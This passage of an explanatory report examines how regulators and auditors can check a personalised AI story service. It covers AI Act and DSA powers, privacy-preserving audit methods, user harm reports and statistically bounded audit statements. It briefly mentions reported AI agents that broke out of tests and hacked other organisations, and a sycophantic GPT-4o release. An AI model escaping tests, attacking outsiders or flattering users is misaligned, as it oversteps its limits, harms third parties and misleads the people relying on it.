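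However, the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which contains few rules for an ordinary story service. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main ones already in force. Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI, generated content must carry machine-readable marks, and systems may not manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The last rule might cover targeted harm like that which Williams and colleagues produced in simulation. No rule requires that Ruth like her stories or that every group benefit from personalisation.

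A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission used the DSA the same day to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services.

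Authorities also face limits on how they can combine what they learn. For a system inside a designated search engine, the risk assessments and audits under the DSA come first. Under the amendments, authorities may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. An official who found unsafe children's stories in a DSA audit might therefore have to obtain the same evidence again under the AI Act.

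The Commission's known inquiries under the AI Act have so far mostly been requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. On 1 September, the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against the two companies over AI agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations, not over personalised output.

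A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules to models during testing unless they escaped and affected the EU market. The rules would presumably not cover a new personalised system that a company was still testing internally either.

US state laws can be narrower but closer to what users experience. California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. From July 2027, they must also report each year, without personal information, how often they referred users to crisis services. These duties apply to the deployed chatbot, whatever it has learned about the user.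 However, a count of referrals can't show how many users needed a referral and didn't get one.

| Provision | Deployed system or model | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 (audits) | Deployed service, though its extent in ChatGPT is unclear | ChatGPT's first audit not yet due |
| DSA, Article 40 (data access) | Records of the deployed service | First researchers' applications in October 2025, before it applied to ChatGPT |
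| AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | Underlying model | Requests for information, with formal proceedings reportedly planned |
| AI Act, powers over systems | Deployed system with its profiles | No reported case about personalised output |
| California's SB 243 | Deployed companion chatbot | First yearly reports due from July 2027 |

With 5 million subscribers, the story service is too small for the DSA's strictest rules. Apart from the few rules in the AI Act, an auditor would probably have to rely on a contract with the developer. The AI Office also accepts confidential reports from people who work with the providers it supervises. An employee's report could quickly reveal a fault that an auditor with test accounts might never find, such as profiles attached to the wrong accounts.

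### Reading private stories

To judge whether a story suits Ruth, an outsider would have to read her profile and perhaps a story based on the quarrel with her sister. An audit could therefore add to the loss of privacy that Cha describes. Ruth's sister also appears in these records, and Ruth can't consent for her.

A consent panel avoids much of this. Subscribers agree to take part, judge their own stories and send the auditor only their verdicts, so nobody else has to read the stories. But some people refuse. Suppose the auditor invites 2,400 randomly chosen subscribers, 1,500 take part, and 930 of those (62%) prefer their personalised story to the generic one. The true figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from 39%, if all 900 who refused would have preferred the generic story, to 76%, if they would all have preferred the personalised one.

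The panel alone therefore can't show that most subscribers benefit. The auditor can assume that subscribers who refused resemble participants with similar reading habits, but should state that assumption.

Aggregate log analysis covers every user without a person reading anyone's records. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries, writes a description of each group and discards groups that are too small. Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group. Sharma and colleagues' later study of harmful conversations took a similar approach.

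This method would suit requirements that concern the whole service, such as keeping Elias the lighthouse keeper from appearing in one story in twenty. It is much less suitable for rare faults, because it discards small groups to protect the people in them. If the tool analysed 100,000 accounts and discarded any group with fewer than 500, a fault that reaches one subscriber in 2,000 would affect about 50 of those accounts and would not appear in the results. Analysing all 5 million accounts would cover about 2,500 affected subscribers, but the fault would appear only if the tool put their stories in the same group.

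Clio's safeguards don't give a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Urania, a system Google researchers proposed in 2025, uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that including or removing one person's data barely changes the results. For a simple count, a common setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. This noise makes no practical difference to a count of 2,500 affected children, but it can hide whether there were three or none.

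Secure access lets an auditor read individual records inside a controlled computer system and take out only the results. Under the DSA, national authorities decide the technical, legal and organisational arrangements for researchers' access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. If the law or the service's terms allow reading without individual consent, this method avoids the bias that arises when some users refuse. It is also the most intrusive of the three methods, because a stranger reads users' private stories.

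An auditor can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers only what they need to check each requirement. A reviewer needs the story but not the profile to find a lethal dose presented as medicine, and also needs the child's age to judge whether a story is safe for a child. Reviewers need most of the profile only to judge whether a story fits the subscriber, and the subscriber can judge that best. It therefore seems sensible to use secure access for universal requirements, aggregate analysis for the whole service and consent panels for fit.

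### Reports from users themselves

Users can also send an auditor examples of what went wrong, which requires no access to anyone else's account. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for doing this with image generators. A user tries requests, compares the results side by side, and reports anything harmful. On the report form, the user describes what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better output would look like. Other users can discuss the report, and a separate group checks whether it makes sense.

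In a study by Deng and colleagues, 45 students looked for harm in images from Stable Diffusion and wrote 164 reports. Comparison was useful, and 74% of the reports involved results from more than one request. One student saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people" and noticing that the Pakistani ones were of much lower quality.

Stable Diffusion had no profiles of the students, so the researchers didn't test the method on personalised output. In the story service, the natural comparison would be between Ruth's story and a generic one for the same request. If a hospital scene appeared only in Ruth's story, her report would already contain a clue to the cause. The report should include the version number and, with her permission, the profile the service used.

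To check the reports, Deng and colleagues asked 84 crowdworkers whether they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. On average, 80.35% could. This figure measures how clear the reports were, not how many people would find the images harmful or how often the generator makes such images. In a few cases, the whole research team understood a report but most crowdworkers didn't. The researchers suspect these reports came from members of groups poorly represented among the crowdworkers.

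That problem would be worse with personalised stories. A stranger can confirm that a story contains a hospital scene and that Ruth had asked for none. But if Ruth reports that an ending is too neat, a majority vote among strangers would only replace her taste with theirs. The service could use majority votes to filter reports about universal requirements, but it should accept reports about fit as the reporter's own verdict.

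Reports also can't show how common a fault is, because they depend on what people decide to look for. Of the 205 labels the students chose for affected groups, 37.1% concerned race and 31.7% gender. Students who viewed more of the researchers' worked examples reported more harms per request, but often submitted close variations on those examples. If readers of the story service sent 50 reports about stereotyped villains and one about a dangerous dose, the auditor couldn't conclude that stereotyping was the more common fault, but both kinds of report would be reasons to draw a sample.

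Reporting also takes work. The students explored an average of five sets of requests per report submitted, and some who wrote few reports found things that professionals considered especially valuable. Deng and colleagues interviewed ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living, and most wondered how to pay fairly for unrecorded work. Several said they would prioritise reports that surprised other users, partly because these could attract bad publicity. The researchers point out that this serves the company more than the people affected. External auditors should therefore see all the reports, including those the company decided not to act on.

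### Two audit statements

Suppose an auditor with secure access examines the invented service for one universal requirement, that no story may present a dangerous dose of medicine as safe. The auditor could sign this statement:

> Between 2 and 15 November 2026, the service ran version 7.2, with profiles active, and sent at least one story to each of its 5 million subscribers. At most 0.14% of the last stories subscribers received in this period presented a dangerous dose of medicine as safe (95% confidence). The auditor drew 6,000 subscribers at random from the full list and had reviewers read the last story sent to each. They found two breaches. They also caught 184 of the 200 breaches the auditor had planted. The 0.14% limit allows for breaches they missed. The service withheld none of the stories. The auditor did not assess any other requirement or whether subscribers liked their stories.

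The figure of 0.14% combines two uncertainties. With two breaches in 6,000 stories, the rate that reviewers would find across the whole service could plausibly be as high as 0.120%. From the planted breaches, the share they catch could be as low as 87.3%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

0.120% / 0.873 ≈ 0.14%

or up to about 7,000 stories. Each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so together they leave a 5% chance. The calculation also assumes that the planted breaches were as hard to notice as real ones.

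The sentence about withheld stories matters as much as the numbers. If the service had refused to show 60 of the 6,000 stories, or their readers had refused consent, the auditor would have to allow that all 60 might be breaches. The breach rate in the sample could then be as high as 62 in 6,000, or just over 1%, which is about seven times the certified limit before adding any margin of error. Privacy protections that let people opt out can therefore prevent an auditor from ruling out a rare fault.

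Now consider a shorter statement:

> The stories are of good quality.

An auditor shouldn't sign this statement, even after reading all 5 million stories. It doesn't specify whose standard the auditor applied. Ruth's ferry mechanic story scores 8.55 by her standard and 3.55 by Owen's, so the statement could be true of that story by her standard and false by his. It also lacks a version, date or failure rate, so no one could repeat the audit and show that it was wrong.

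The auditor could report that 62% of the 1,500 subscribers who took part in a blind test preferred their own story to a generic one, and that another 900 declined the invitation. This claim is about readers' choices, so someone else could check it with a new panel. Even the weaker claim that "most of the stories are of good quality" still lacks a standard to judge them by. The test result may disappoint a developer who wanted a certificate of quality, but it is more informative.

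### When a finding expires

The statement an auditor can defend applies to one version of the model and one fortnight. The service may replace the model the next day, and if it licenses the model from another firm, that firm may update it without warning. Profiles also grow with every rating, so the same version may write differently for Ruth in the spring. Subscribers change too. If 3% leave each month and as many join, 31% of the subscribers a year later will have joined since the audit.

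Each kind of change calls for a different repeat:

| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or how it uses profiles | Universal requirements and profile swaps before release, then blind tests with readers |
| How the service builds profiles | Profile swaps and blind tests, especially for readers with short histories |
| Who subscribes, such as a first group of children | A random sample that includes enough of the new group |
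| The written rule | Marking of the stored sample against the new rule |
| The number of user reports about one fault | A sample of accounts like those in the reports |
| Nothing that the service knows of, but six months have passed | The original audit with a new sample |

A rule about changes to the model works only if the auditor learns about them. The auditor can keep some test accounts with fixed histories and send the same requests from them every month, 20 times each, then use Cen and Shah's test to compare this month's stories with last month's. If the stories for these accounts have changed, the model or its instructions have probably changed too. If only the stories that real subscribers receive have changed, the cause is more likely to be new profiles, new subscribers or new kinds of request.

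A yearly audit can easily miss a brief fault. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about four days before OpenAI began to withdraw it. A yearly audit that sampled one random fortnight would have about a 5% chance of including any of those days.

The story service could spread its 6,000 stories over the whole year, reading about 16 a day. A four-day fault that spoiled one story in ten would almost certainly appear among the roughly 66 stories read from those days, and one that spoiled one in a hundred would have about an even chance of appearing. But the auditor could certify less about each version. If a version ran for a month, the auditor would have read only about 500 of its stories, and even with no breaches could certify only that the breach rate was below about 0.6%.

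The EU's amendments to the AI Act include a similar rule for promises that companies make to end an investigation. The AI Office can make such a promise binding and close the case, but may reopen it if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promise, or the information it supplied was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. An audit contract could include the same conditions and count a new model version as a material change unless the developer can show that it behaves the same for the test accounts.
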